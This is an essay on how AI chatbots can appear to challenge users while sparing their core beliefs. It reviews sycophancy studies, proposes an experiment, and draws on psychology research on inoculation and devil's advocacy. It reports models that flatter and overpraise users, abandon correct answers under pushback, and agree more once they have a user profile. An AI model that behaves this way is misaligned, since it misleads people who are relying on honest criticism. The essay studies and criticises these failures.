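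Raters also disliked challenges to sound claims. The answers they preferred were less likely to contain one than the answers they rejected, by 2.5, 4.1 and 0.7 points respectively. A chatbot that made baseless objections to seem tough would probably lose approval. But this penalty wouldn't apply to a performative challenge made up of true but minor criticisms.

The more relevant results come from cases where people who had invited criticism made false claims. In Chatbot Arena, where real users vote, the more agreeable answer lost more often than it won, by 3.5 points. It won more often than it lost in the other two datasets, by 4.1 points in Community Alignment and by 6.7 in the Anthropic dataset, where crowd-workers chose as if they had written the requests themselves. A wish to be challenged can evidently affect which answers people prefer, but it doesn't always outweigh the appeal of agreement.

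### Answers that pass as challenges

Keough (2026), in *The Granularity Gap*, came close to counting answers that only look like challenges. Keough gave 350 prompts to eight versions of Google's Gemini. Some asked the model to accept bad arithmetic or approve of past wrongdoing, and others demanded praise for the user's intellect. A Gemini model then scored the 8,830 answers from 1 to 5 for sycophancy, and separately for how far they refused the request. Keough counted an answer as a challenge if it at least partly refused. Of these challenges, 1,658 scored 3 or more for sycophancy, or 18.8% of all the answers.

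In one case, the user wanted to claim 90% of their house as a home office for tax and asked the model to validate their protest. The model replied that it could "absolutely validate the spirit of your protest" and described a clash between modern knowledge work and rigid tax rules, then declined to support the claim. This partly resembles performative challenge, because the user meets some resistance but keeps the underlying belief that the rules are unfair to people like them. However, the user had asked for validation rather than a challenge.

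Other answers in the group contain no challenge. In one, a user who said they had invented a colour called "Blellow" asked the model to call it a breakthrough. The model did so, compared the user to Leonardo da Vinci and received the maximum score for sycophancy. The scoring still counted this as a challenge, because inventing a colour is harmless and the model had not carried out a harmful request.

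So "challenged" in this study means refused, and it can mean even less when there is nothing to refuse. Keough later had three more AI judges score 1,200 of the answers and searched the reasoning of all four judges. In at least 26% of votes, the reasoning included a note that the prompt contained no harmful request. The share rose to 52% for requests for approval of lifestyle choices, the largest category, with 502 of the 1,658 answers. The true number of hollow challenges among these answers could be far below 1,658.

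The scores are also shaky. All but ten of the 1,658 answers fell in the middle of the sycophancy scale, where the four judges disagreed most. In that band, the judges' highest and lowest scores were 1.66 points apart on average, compared with 0.14 for answers with little or no sycophancy. The main judge, Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview, was also one of the eight models under test. It doesn't seem to have been lenient, since a DeepSeek judge gave sycophancy scores 0.34 points lower on average.

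The human check was weak. The five people who rated 73 answers were Keough, three of Keough's relatives and one other person from the same circle. Their sycophancy scores had a correlation of only 0.23 with the judge's.

Keough also tested two instructions. The shorter, which was five short sentences long, told the model to put truth above agreement and to challenge false premises explicitly. It reduced average sycophancy from 2.21 to 1.16, and from 3.27 to 1.28 on prompts that demanded praise. That is a large effect for an instruction any developer could add, and larger than some other tests of such instructions have found.

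The longer instruction made the model check the user's claims and state "I must challenge this" or "I can agree" before answering. Nearly every answer counted as a challenge, as with the shorter instruction, but average sycophancy was higher than with the shorter one, at 1.42. The difference was modest, and one of the eight models showed the opposite pattern. Still, the result suggests that a model can say it is challenging a user and soften the challenge anyway.

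Neither result shows which beliefs the models would challenge if they had a choice. The founder's belief that customers will pay is a forecast, so a model might not treat it as a false premise even when given the shorter instruction.

*The Doctor Will Agree With You Now* (Kim, Luo and colleagues, 2026) found a gap between wording and substance in the reverse situation, where the user objects to the model. Ten models answered medical questions, and a simulated user then pushed back four times, beginning with mild confusion and ending with open distrust of AI. Gemini 2.5 Flash kept its diagnosis through all four rounds in 94% of 897 diagnostic cases, and Claude Haiku 4.5 did so in 5%.

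Models that held firm and models that gave way used much the same polite phrases, such as "You're absolutely right to push back", but seemed to differ in what they said next. Gemini models tended towards a pattern that Kim and colleagues call "Yes, but". One agreed that a certain jaw tumour mostly affects younger patients, then explained why the diagnosis still fitted an older patient. Claude models tended towards "Yes, and". One praised the user's objection, then listed evidence for a different diagnosis, a bacterial skin infection.

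A model that says "I'd push back on that" may not be contesting anything important, just as one that says "you're right" may not be giving in. This is only an analogy, because the study didn't test challenge signals. The two patterns come from reading the answers, and Kim and colleagues say further work would have to establish whether they cause anything. The comparison between companies also needs some caution, because the Claude models ran with a cap on answer length and without extended reasoning.

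The medical study does measure well whether a model keeps its position after the user replies. That matters for the kind of performative challenge in which the AI raises a real objection, such as the trial result, and then drops it when the founder protests. On a second set of questions with known answers, GPT-5 abandoned 88% of its correct answers by the fourth round, but only 68% of its incorrect ones. However, the simulated user had nothing to lose by being wrong, so the study can't show whether models give way more readily on beliefs that matter to people.

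Praise can also disguise a weak challenge, as when the AI tells the founder that few people could take such criticism. Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Praise*, measured praise separately from agreement, since a model can disagree with someone and still overpraise them. They define excess praise as

X = max(0, P − W)

where P is the amount of praise in the answer and W is the amount the situation warrants. W rises with the quality of what the user contributed, relative to what one would expect from that user. A five-year-old who solves a simple sum therefore deserves more praise than an engineer who solves it.

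By this measure, GPT-5.4 overpraised users in 15.1% of its answers and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 12.0%. The rates varied widely by subject. Claude overpraised in 0.3% of its answers about chemistry and 41.9% of its answers about moral reasoning, where GPT-5.4 reached 53.9%. Claude also found a "poetic, contemplative quality" in the statement that the universe is "the ground of a jumble of balance".

Excess praise was thus most common where people are likely to hold some of their core beliefs and where the model's answers can't be checked against an answer key. Praise could do the most there to make a weak challenge acceptable. But these rates include praise whether or not the model also raised an objection, so they don't show how often the two occur together. People also disagree about how much praise is too much. Two experienced schoolteachers who judged the answers independently agreed only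 moderately with the researchers.

### Pushback in real conversations

Most of these tests used prompts written for the purpose. Anthropic instead sampled a million conversations with Claude from March and April 2026, kept about 639,000 from different users, and picked out those in which people wanted personal guidance. Its automatic classifier found sycophancy in 9% of these conversations, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality.

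People's beliefs about God and their marriages are often core, so these figures are consistent with Claude sparing core beliefs, but also with Claude struggling wherever nobody can check the answer. A classifier could also easily mistake reasonable tact for sycophancy, for example when a grieving person asks about an afterlife and may want comfort.

The classifier's criteria, which Willison quotes, would catch some performative challenges. One criterion was whether Claude maintained its position when challenged, which would expose an unearned concession. Another was whether praise was proportionate, which might catch a compliment on the founder's openness. But a blunt list of minor faults would meet the criterion for willingness to push back. The final criterion was whether Claude spoke frankly regardless of what the person wanted to hear, and to apply it to such a list, the classifier would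 have to detect what the list left out.

Anthropic then trained a newer model, Claude Opus 4.7, on data about relationship guidance. Its sycophancy rate in that area was half that of Opus 4.6, and it also improved in other areas. If Anthropic measured this with the same criteria, some of the improvement could be harmless pushback, though all of it could be better advice. A developer could find out by checking what the newer model pushed back on in conversations.

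### Assumptions that go unquestioned

A model can also leave a belief alone by building on it without comment. *ELEPHANT* tested 11 models on 3,777 Reddit advice-forum statements that rested on a doubtful assumption, such as "I think my partner doesn't care about me". The models left the assumption unchallenged in 86% of cases.

Many of these assumptions would be painful to give up or to hold. But the statements came without context, and the people who wrote them hadn't asked for a challenge. Accepting some of the assumptions is reasonable, since some partners really don't care. The researchers allowed for this by counting only acceptance above 50% towards a model's score, though the 50% threshold was arbitrary.

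The researchers also tested whether models side with whoever is asking. They collected 1,591 posts by people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the right, and had GPT-4o rewrite each one from the other person's point of view. Then they asked the models for a one-word verdict on each version. On average, the models cleared both people in 48% of the conflicts. In a separate run, the models answered freely, and the researchers checked whether each answer was indirect and whether it accepted the writer's framing of the conflict.

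| Model | Cleared both sides | Was indirect with both | Accepted both framings | Left a doubtful assumption alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 40% | 60% | 74% | 84% |
| GPT-5 | 22% | 14% | 81% | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 15% | 36% | 59% | 82% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 15% | 4% | 46% | 78% |
| Average of all 11 | 48% | 41% | 76% | 86% |

The first three columns of figures concern the rewritten conflicts, and the last concerns the forum statements.

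GPT-5 was much more direct than GPT-4o and much less likely to clear both sides of blame, so it would have seemed the tougher adviser. Yet it accepted the user's framing more often than GPT-4o, and it left doubtful assumptions unchallenged more often than any other model in the study. A model can therefore become blunter without becoming more willing to question what a person takes for granted. Performative challenge would produce this pattern, but so could many other differences between the two models. For example, GPT-5 may have been better at giving practical answers to the question as asked.

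A model that clears both sides of a dispute isn't necessarily adjusting its verdict to please each user. Each version of a story contained only what one side chose to tell, and an honest friend who heard only that version might side with the teller too. The rewritten versions may also have made the wrongdoer's case sound better than it was. The verdicts show whose side a model takes, but not which of that person's beliefs it would contest if asked.

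*ELEPHANT* also suggests that when models leave a user's assumptions unquestioned, it may not be because people preferred such answers. It compared preferred and rejected answers in several preference datasets and found that the preferred ones were more validating and less direct, but no more likely to accept the user's framing. In the largest sample, 55% of the preferred answers and 55% of the rejected ones accepted it.

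If raters neither penalise nor reward an answer for questioning an assumption, training on their choices won't push a model towards or away from doing so. The model could go on accepting assumptions as it did before approval training, without having learned that questioning them lowers approval. That would be a different failure from performative challenge, and penalising avoidance wouldn't necessarily fix it. However, the raters mostly saw ordinary requests and might have reacted differently to an answer that questioned something they cared about.

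### The same claim from different people

The closest existing test of whether a model's criticism depends on the user is the personalisation part of Bhattacharjee and colleagues' study. Many chatbots keep a profile of each user and read it before answering. The researchers gave each model the same message with and without a one-paragraph profile of its supposed author, an invented user.

Adding the profile raised inappropriate agreement in all 14 models, by an average of 7.0 percentage points. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of somebody else made little difference, and a long conversation about maths, science and coding lowered inappropriate agreement by 1.45 points, so neither extra text nor conversation length alone can explain the increase. The profile had a smaller effect when such a conversation came between it and the message.

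The models became less willing to contest the same claim once they knew who was speaking, which is a serious concern for anyone who relies on a chatbot that knows them well. Some of the change could be legitimate, because a profile can contain evidence. For example, a nurse's claim about hospital routines deserves more trust than a stranger's. But the messages contained claims that the researchers had already judged false, disputed or impossible to verify, and many of these relied on a person's expertise in areas where it didn't apply.

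The profiles were also tidier than real ones, because each message was designed to suit its invented author. Bhattacharjee and colleagues think the effect is probably smaller in ordinary use, where information about a user is sparse and scattered.

The experiment didn't vary how much the user would mind being wrong. A profile mixes a person's job, politics, health and tastes, and any of these could have made the model more agreeable. We also don't know whether a model that stopped contesting the claim criticised something safer instead.

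Newer models have since replaced most of those in these studies. Among the models tested, the newer ones often did better, but not on everything, as GPT-5's results on assumptions show. Improvement on one measure is therefore weak evidence about a fault nobody has measured.

### Why researchers have mostly studied open agreement

Subtle sycophancy has received less attention than open sycophancy, partly because it is harder to define. Ye and colleagues reviewed 70 papers and sorted them by whether they dealt with open behaviour, such as agreement and praise, or implicit behaviour, such as selective framing and omission. Because a paper could fall into several categories, this produced 130 entries, 97 for open behaviour and 33 for implicit behaviour. The implicit entries included 11 for carrying on without correcting a user's flawed premise and 16 for favouring a user's opinion through framing,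 hedging or omission.

Performative challenge mostly belongs among these implicit forms, because the fault lies in what the answer leaves out. It fits imperfectly, however, because the model doesn't just omit a counterargument to the core belief but also supplies counterarguments to something else.

The 106 experts whom Ye and colleagues surveyed would probably disagree about whether performative challenge is sycophantic. They rated behaviours from −3 to +3, with higher scores meaning more sycophantic. Behaviour that favoured a user's position scored about the same whether it was implicit (1.20) or open (1.13). Behaviour directed at the user as a person scored 1.15 when it was open, such as unwarranted praise, but only 0.14 when it was implicit, such as softened feedback.

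An AI that ignores the founder's trial result protects both her position and her feelings. An expert who sees this as selective use of evidence would probably call it sycophantic, but one who sees it as tact might not. The 106 experts disagreed so much that one expert's ratings were a poor predictor of another's, although the average across all of them was very stable.

Tests that define sycophancy differently also produce conflicting rankings. Ye and colleagues point out that *ELEPHANT* ranks Gemini as the least sycophantic of the models it covers, while SycEval, which tests whether models give way to factual rebuttals, ranks Gemini as the most sycophantic. The two tests used different models and tasks, so both rankings may be right. When a company reports lower sycophancy on one test, readers learn very little about how its model would do on the other, and nothing about which beliefs the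 model contests. Ye and colleagues also say that the published rules of behaviour from OpenAI and Anthropic don't clearly cover implicit sycophancy.

### The missing experiment

A direct test would need people with real plans or convictions and several beliefs that an AI could contest. It could work as follows.

1. Each participant describes a plan and lists the beliefs behind it. For each belief, the researchers record how many of the others would fall with it, using hypothetical questions like those that political psychologists use to map belief systems. They also ask how much the participant would mind giving it up.
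2. Experts who know the facts, but not the participant's feelings, rate how strong the evidence is against each belief.
3. The participant asks an AI to challenge the plan, and replies once to what it says.
4. Graders who haven't seen any of the ratings record which belief the AI mainly contests, and whether it is still contesting that belief after the reply.

The researchers could then estimate the chance that the AI makes belief *i* its main target:

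P(i) = exp(a·eᵢ + b·dᵢ − c·mᵢ) ÷ Σⱼ exp(a·eⱼ + b·dⱼ − c·mⱼ)

Here e is the strength of the evidence against a belief, d is how much else depends on it, and m is how much the person would mind giving it up. The sum runs over all the person's beliefs. The weights a, b and c measure how strongly e, d and m affect the AI's choice. If the AI follows the evidence, a is positive and c is zero. If it makes performative challenges, c is positive, so the more the person would mind giving up a belief, the less likely the AI is to contest it, even when the evidence is equally strong.

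A made-up case shows how much c can matter. Suppose the founder has only two beliefs, that customers will pay and that the name is good. For the belief about payment, the evidence against it rates 3 and how much she would mind losing it also rates 3. For the belief about the name, those ratings are 1 and 0. If we ignore dependence and set a to 1, the AI makes payment its main target 88% of the time when c is 0 and 27% of the time when c is 1.

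Combining dependence and attachment into a single rating of how core a belief is could hide the fault. A good adviser has reason to look hardest at beliefs that other beliefs depend on, because errors there do the most damage, so b should probably be positive. An AI might challenge such beliefs more because they matter and less because people mind. With a single rating, the two effects could cancel out, and the AI would appear to challenge core beliefs as much as any others.

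The harder problem is that people may be attached to a belief because they have good evidence for it, some of it unstated. The experts would then overrate the evidence against the belief, and an AI that guessed the user had unstated evidence would look evasive. A second part of the study should use invented plans, as in the swap test, and randomly assign which belief the user would hate to give up. The study could then test whether the pattern occurs in ordinary use, with real participants, and whether attachment causes it, with the invented plans.

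The invented part can be small. Suppose each plan contains two beliefs with equally strong evidence against them and the same number of other beliefs depending on them, and the user is randomly assigned an attachment to one of the two. An AI that ignored attachment would choose to challenge that belief half the time. If an AI chose it only 40% of the time, about 194 plans would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Each trial would start from a known flaw, unlike Goedecke's story of a model that reversed its own advice.

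Some further comparisons would help to explain a positive result:

- Half the participants could ask for ordinary feedback instead of a challenge. If c were just as large among those who asked for a challenge, their request would have made the AI sound tougher without making it any more willing to contest what they cared about.
- The researchers could add a rating of how much people *in general* would mind giving up each belief, to catch an AI that avoids a sensitive subject with everyone.
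- Showing the AI each plan as a stranger's would reveal whether it could have found the objection it didn't make.
- Participants could rate the answers. If they gave lower ratings to well-founded objections the more they minded losing the belief, training on their approval would give a model a reason to avoid such objections.

Even all this wouldn't show that approval training was responsible, because a model could have learned the same tact from the human conversations in its original training text. To find out, the researchers would have to repeat the test on copies of a model from before and after approval training and see whether c grows.

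## What a weak challenge does to the belief it spares

Even if this experiment showed that chatbots make performative challenges, we would still need to know how much harm those challenges do. The founder may keep the same belief and improve only her font. Or she may become harder to persuade, so that an investor who later asks about the trial can't change her mind.

Psychologists have found three ways an unsuccessful challenge can protect a belief. They studied people responding to other people or to written messages, not to AI, and did not test performative challenge.

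### Weakened arguments

William McGuire, who also ran the questionnaire experiment on connected beliefs, compared people with unquestioned beliefs to someone raised in a germ-free environment, who looks healthy but has no defences. The first good objection they meet may overwhelm them. His inoculation theory proposes that a weakened objection might protect a belief, as a vaccine protects the body by exposing it to a weakened germ.

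In 1961, McGuire and Demetrios Papageorgis tested whether hearing refuted objections to a belief protects it from later attack. They used truisms, beliefs that nearly everyone holds and hardly anyone questions. *Sixty Years Later* (Fransen, Mollen and colleagues, 2023) describes how some participants got arguments against a truism along with refutations of them, some got only arguments in its favour, and some got neither. A few days later, they all faced a strong attack on the truism. Those who had been given the refuted objections changed their minds least.

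The original report gave too little statistical detail to show how large the effect was, so Fransen and colleagues repeated the experiment with 679 students in the Netherlands. They used two truisms, that antibiotics have been very important to mankind and that investing in education is important. The attack came two to seven days after the first reading, and students rated their belief from 1 to 15 before and after it.

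| What students read first | Belief before the attack | Belief after the attack | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objections with refutations | 12.91 | 11.51 | 1.40 |
| Supporting arguments | 13.38 | 10.97 | 2.40 |
| Nothing | 13.13 | 10.91 | 2.22 |

The inoculated students lost one point less than those who had read supporting arguments. But nearly half of that advantage came from their being less convinced before the attack. Afterward, they were only about half a point more convinced than the other groups. The result also varied by subject, and on antibiotics, inoculated students didn't lose significantly less than students who had read nothing.

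The replication may also make inoculation look more protective than it is, because Fransen and colleagues dropped 188 students who rated either belief below 10 after the first reading. If the refuted objections had badly shaken some students, this rule would have removed them before the attack.

Other experiments have had similar results on the whole, though some found no effect or the opposite one. Banas and Rains (2010) pooled them in a meta-analysis. Fransen and colleagues quote its figures, which show that inoculation beat no treatment by about 0.4 standard deviations and beat supporting arguments by about 0.2.

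An important question about performative challenge is whether a weak objection protects a belief against *other* objections. McGuire (1961), in *The Effectiveness of Supportive and Refutational Defenses in Immunizing and Restoring Beliefs*, tested this on 168 students at the University of Illinois, using health truisms such as the value of brushing your teeth after every meal. Belief averaged 12.44 out of 15 when it was not attacked, and 9.94 when it was attacked and students had read nothing beforehand. The table shows belief after the attack among students who had read something first.

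| What students read first | Attack used the refuted objections | Attack used new objections |
|---|---|---|
| Supporting arguments only | Not applicable | 10.54 |
| Refuted objections only | 12.16 | 9.96 |
| Supporting arguments, then refuted objections | 11.68 | 11.30 |
| Refuted objections, then supporting arguments | 11.35 | 11.19 |

Students who had read only refuted objections resisted those same objections almost completely, but new objections weakened their beliefs as much as if they had read nothing. Reading refuted objections protected against new ones only when the students also read supporting arguments. McGuire mentions other studies in which refuted objections alone gave some protection against new ones, though less than against the objections already refuted.

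If the founder reacts as these students did, complaints about fonts won't inoculate her, because they contain no objection to her belief that customers will pay. The question about spreadsheets does raise an objection, and answering it will prepare her for the next person who asks. But the trial result would still be a new argument to her. She would probably resist it better if, in addition to refuting the spreadsheet objection, she had heard from the AI why demand looks strong.

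The AI that mentions the trial and then backs down is more worrying. It gives her the best argument against her belief and lets her refute it, and McGuire's students were best protected against exactly the arguments they had seen refuted. When the investor brings up the 3 in 40, she will have a reply that seemed to work before. If the AI had never mentioned the trial, the argument would at least have been new to her when someone else raised it.

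Her belief isn't a truism, however. She has been defending it for a year, so one more easy objection may add little resistance. *Immunization of a controverted belief through group discussion* (Quereshi and Strauss, 1980) extended the theory to a disputed belief that people had to defend in a live discussion, with mixed results. Inoculation may be a greater danger for beliefs that people have rarely had to defend, such as a man's belief that he is a good father.

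### Beating an objection that looked strong

Inoculation affects how well people resist the next argument. Resisting an argument can also make them surer that they were right.

*What Doesn't Kill Me Makes Me Stronger* (Tormala and Petty, 2002) reports several experiments in which people who resisted a persuasive message became more certain of their original attitude. This happened only if they believed the attack was strong and noticed that they had resisted it. When they believed the attack was weak, their certainty didn't change. Greater certainty also affected how people resisted later attacks and how closely their intentions matched their attitudes. The founder might therefore become more willing to remortgage her house and harder to argue with.

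A person can reasonably grow more certain of a belief after answering a strong objection to it. If the founder's belief were false, a good objection should be hard to answer, so answering it well is evidence that she is right. Answering the spreadsheet question gives no such evidence, because she could answer it equally well whether or not customers will pay. An AI's concession isn't evidence either if the AI concedes to every reply.

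By this account, the most harmful objection is one that looks strong but is easy to answer. An AI could create one just by changing how it introduces a weak objection. If it says "This could sink your company" before asking whether people could just use a spreadsheet, the question is no harder than before, but she may feel she has survived a serious challenge. Challenge signals might therefore not only win her approval but also make her more certain, even when the objection alone would have left her certainty unchanged.

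Later experiments found that resisting a message made people more certain of their original view when the message came from an expert source, but not when the source had little expertise. The effect also appeared mainly in people who thought carefully about the message. Someone who asks an AI to criticize a plan harshly may well regard the AI as knowledgeable and think hard about its answer. If so, people who seriously want to be challenged would be more susceptible to this effect than people who skim the answer.

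*A new look at the consequences of attitude certainty* (2008) reported three experiments in which greater certainty made one-sided attitudes more resistant to persuasion but mixed attitudes less resistant. This suggests that certainty amplifies whatever state a person is already in. The founder lies awake worrying about payment. If her feelings about it are mixed, becoming surer of them might make her more open to the trial result.

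### Critics who don't mean it

A performative challenge can also fail because the person doesn't take the critic seriously. Charlan Nemeth, a psychologist at the University of California, Berkeley, has spent much of her career comparing sincere dissenters with people who have agreed to play devil's advocate.

*How to Make the Best Decisions* (Spirituality & Health, 2018) includes her account of one experiment. Participants considered how much compensation somebody should receive, and all favoured a low amount. They then read arguments that seemed to come from other people but had been written in advance by the experimenters. In some groups, one of these people argued for high compensation. The experimenters told participants either that this was the person's real opinion or that they had asked for a devil's advocate, but the arguments were identical. Afterwards, participants listed their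 thoughts about the case.

The devil's advocate mostly led people to think of further support for their original view, while the real dissenter led them to consider more sides of the question. Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001) followed this up in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*. They counted and judged the solutions people came up with, and this time also varied what participants knew about the devil's advocate's own opinion. In one version, participants knew that the devil's advocate believed the assigned position. The real dissenter still stimulated better work than any of the devil's advocates, so sincerity doesn't seem to be enough when the role is assigned.

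That is a problem for anyone who asks an AI for a challenge, because typing "tear my plan apart" makes the AI a devil's advocate. Even if the AI raises the trial result and sticks to it, the founder may think it would have attacked any plan, and focus on defending hers. An objection she hadn't asked for might affect her more, though she might also like it less.

Assigned criticism can still be useful. In *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, Stone, Sivitanides and Magro gave 25 groups a complicated planning task. Some used a devil's advocate, and others used dialectical inquiry, which sets a plan against a rival plan built on opposite assumptions. The devil's advocate groups identified better assumptions but took longer to produce a plan. This matters for the founder, who needs to examine assumptions most of all. But the study compared two kinds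 of arranged dissent, so it doesn't show how either compares with a person who really disagrees.

John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that you had to hear opposing arguments from people who believed them, "who defend them in earnest, and do their very utmost for them". Otherwise you would never feel the full force of the difficulty. He thought it wasn't enough to hear the arguments from your own teachers, along with refutations, which is roughly what McGuire gave his students. But if an important truth had no opponents, Mill thought we should imagine some and give them "the strongest arguments which the most skilful devil's advocate can conjure up".

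We can check an AI for some of what makes a sincere critic valuable without settling whether language models believe anything, which is disputed. A sincere critic would make the same objection without being asked to criticise, keep to it until given a good reason to drop it, and let it affect their other judgements. The founder could present her plan to a fresh copy of the AI as a stranger's and ask how likely the business is to break even. If the AI tells her that nobody will pay but the fresh copy estimates 80%, the objection is performative. An estimate of 5% would show that an AI that talks to her about fonts is leaving out a more serious objection.

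Nemeth's participants heard the same arguments either way, so their thinking changed because of what they had been told about the person making them. An AI might get a similar effect by sounding sincere, for example by writing "I'm not just playing devil's advocate here, this really worries me" before a remark about the name. If evaluators like that sentence, approval training can make it more common whether or not it is true.

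### When the critic is an AI

The findings on inoculation, certainty and dissent may not apply to chatbots. People might not feel that they have won an argument against an AI, or might never have seen it as a sincere critic.

Salvador (2026), in *Study links conflicting AI advice to lower confidence in decisions*, describes an experiment with 440 people whose judgements conflicted with a computer's recommendation. Advice labelled as coming from AI was associated with lower confidence, and the drop was larger among people who rejected the advice. Tormala and Petty's work might lead one to expect the opposite, since these people had resisted. Perhaps rejecting a recommendation doesn't feel like winning an argument, or perhaps people who reject advice differ in other ways from people who accept it, since participants chose which to do.

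If the same happens with objections to a plan, hearing about the trial could leave the founder less sure that customers will pay, even if she dismissed it. A performative challenge contains no objection to that belief, and she may take the omission as agreement. If the omission affects her the way open affirmation affected people in Cheng and colleagues' experiments, she could become more sure that customers will pay, even though most of what she read was criticism.

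How an AI presents its case also seems to matter. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025), a preregistered experiment with 304 people, varied the detail and confidence of the AI's answers. Detailed answers with medium confidence were associated with the largest overall changes in belief. Very confident answers also changed people's beliefs, but led fewer of them to switch sides. This suggests the AI should give the founder the trial figures, explain that she needs 12 subscribers in 40, and admit that the trial users may have been unusual. A forceful "I have to be brutal with you" may make her feel more challenged without making her more likely to change her mind.

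AI can weaken some firm beliefs. PsyPost's *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies* reports that people became less certain of a conspiracy theory they believed after AI conversations tailored to it. But none of these studies compared an objection to a core belief with an objection to something trivial.

### The case for mild challenge

Even an easy objection can do some good. Mill thought that a true belief nobody disputes becomes "a dead dogma, not a living truth", because people repeat it after forgetting the reasons for it. To answer the spreadsheet question, the founder has to say why people would pay. She might say that everyone who tries the app loves it, and then wonder for the first time whether people who love an app usually pay for it, which is the question the AI should have asked.

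A little of McGuire's evidence fits this. Students who read refuted objections and then faced no attack had an average belief of 11.30, compared with 12.44 for students who read nothing. If anything, the refuted objections made students slightly less sure at first. Whether that doubt grows probably depends on whether somebody follows it up.

Inoculation is also useful when the belief is true. Fransen and colleagues suggest using it to protect people's belief in vaccination and climate change from misinformation. If 31 of the 40 trial users had subscribed, practising on easy objections would help the founder stay confident in front of a hostile investor. But the method protects false beliefs as well as true ones, and an AI that chooses its objections to please her won't take into account whether hers is true.

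Weak criticism may be most useful in groups. In Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth says that one person who challenges a unanimous majority frees others to think for themselves, even if that person is wrong. In an experiment she and her co-workers ran in the United States and France, groups told to debate and even criticise generally produced more ideas than groups given the usual brainstorming rule against criticism. So if the founder's whole team read the AI's complaint about the name, a quiet developer might feel able to mention the trial, but a founder who reads it alone gets no such help.

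## Can the wish to be challenged correct the person who has it?

Training an AI on an evaluator's approval normally can't correct a mistake that the evaluator shares. But a founder who asks for harsh criticism wants to hear about her mistakes. If that wish affects which answers she approves of, training on her approval might correct them.

1. Evaluators want their beliefs challenged, including the ones they are sure of.
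2. They give higher ratings to answers that do this.
3. They can tell a real challenge from a performative one.
4. A system trained on those ratings will contest a core belief when the evidence tells against it.

If all four premises are true, a model trained on approval could correct people about things they would never have thought to question. The third is the hardest to defend.

### Wanting a challenge and rewarding it

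The first premise is easy to accept in general terms. Everybody has been wrong before, and the founder would be remarkably lucky if everything she believes today were true. She can want to be corrected wherever she is wrong without knowing where that is. But if she goes through her beliefs one at a time, she won't find any she thinks are false.

The philosopher Saul Kripke turned this into a paradox, which Gilbert Harman published in 1973. If the founder knows that customers will pay, then any evidence that they won't must be misleading. She doesn't want to be misled, so it seems she should decide now to ignore such evidence. Someone who reasons like this can sincerely ask for criticism and still think that criticism of her surest beliefs is a waste of time. Harman answered that new evidence can destroy knowledge. Even if the founder knew before the trial that customers would pay, she no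 longer knows it after seeing that only 3 of 40 users subscribed, so she can't use that knowledge to dismiss the result.

It is therefore reasonable to want a challenge even where you feel sure, but we don't know how many people do. In most experiments on AI persuasion, researchers decide who gets an argument. New Atlas' *Purpose-built chatbot debunks conspiracy theories* reports that the researchers behind the chatbot think the difficulty is getting people to talk to it willingly.

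The evidence for the second premise is mixed. People who signal openness to disagreement prefer agreeable answers less strongly, but higher stakes may strengthen that preference. In Chatbot Arena, where people vote on answers to their own questions, Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that the margin for the more agreeable answer rose from 7.8 percentage points when stakes were low to 16.3 when they were high. In the Anthropic dataset, where crowd-workers only imagined having written the requests, the margin fell from 12.5 to 2.9. Perhaps people want agreement most when they themselves have something to lose, although the datasets differ in many other ways and some of the agreement was warranted.

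The founder could try to protect herself by promising, before she reads the answer, to give it full marks if it finds the most serious flaw in her plan, however much she dislikes hearing it. That would help, but she would still have to recognise that flaw as the most serious one.

### Judging an objection by the belief it attacks

Suppose the AI tells the founder, without giving reasons, that too few people will pay. Her belief that enough people will pay affects whether she thinks this is good advice.

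Suppose a woman with a business plan is 95% sure that enough customers will pay, and thinks the AI she consults is equally likely to be a good critic or a careless one. A good critic would contest her belief 80% of the time if it were false and 10% of the time if it were true. A careless critic would contest it 45% of the time in either case. She therefore expects a good critic to contest it only 13.5% of the time, so an objection is more than three times as likely to come from a careless one. When the AI objects, her estimate that it is a good critic falls from 50% to 23%, while her confidence that enough customers will pay falls only from 95% to 89%. If she had been undecided about whether they would pay, the same objection wouldn't have lowered her opinion of the AI.

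If someone who wants to be challenged is sure of something false, she can reasonably conclude that an accurate critic is incompetent. The surer she is, the more incompetent the critic will look, so an AI trained on her ratings would learn to avoid the objections she most needs.

However, this assumes that the founder judges the critic only by its conclusion. A critic can also give reasons, and a good reason is often easier to recognise than to find, just as a sudoku may take an hour to solve but a minute to check. She never thought to compare the trial with her break-even point, but once the AI points out that she needs 12 subscribers in 40 and got 3, she can find both numbers in her own plan. She doesn't have to trust the AI, and her hopes for the app don't affect the arithmetic.

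Her hopes may still lead her to dismiss it by deciding that the trial users weren't typical. But she can check that excuse against her other beliefs, such as what she knows about how she recruited the users. The philosopher Otto Neurath compared us to sailors who must rebuild their ship at sea and can replace any plank as long as they have others to stand on. Similarly, people can judge an attack on one core belief using their other beliefs.

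This stops working when people judge an objection by the same belief it attacks. If the founder is convinced that figures mislead and she should trust her instincts, she will think the trial result is a poor objection, however easily she can check it. Similarly, raters who accepted slavery might have seen no merit in an appeal to equal rights, though some could still have noticed that keeping slaves conflicted with the religion they professed. An objection to a core belief is most likely to persuade someone when it starts from something else they believe.

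### Talking people out of conspiracy theories

Research on conspiracy theories provides the best evidence that people can recognise a good argument against a belief they care about. Many psychologists had thought conspiracy beliefs were nearly immune to evidence because they satisfy a need for control or certainty.

Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, had 2,190 believers describe a conspiracy theory in their own words and explain why they believed it. Some then talked for about eight minutes with GPT-4 Turbo, which responded to the evidence they had given. The others talked to it about something unrelated. On a 0-to-100 scale, belief fell 16.8 points more in the first group than in the second in one experiment, and 12.3 points more in another. Two months after the first experiment, the drop hadn't faded.

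People also rated how important the theory was to their understanding of the world, which comes close to measuring whether it was a core belief. The more important it was, the less the conversation changed their minds, but belief still fell by 5.8 points among those who gave the highest rating.

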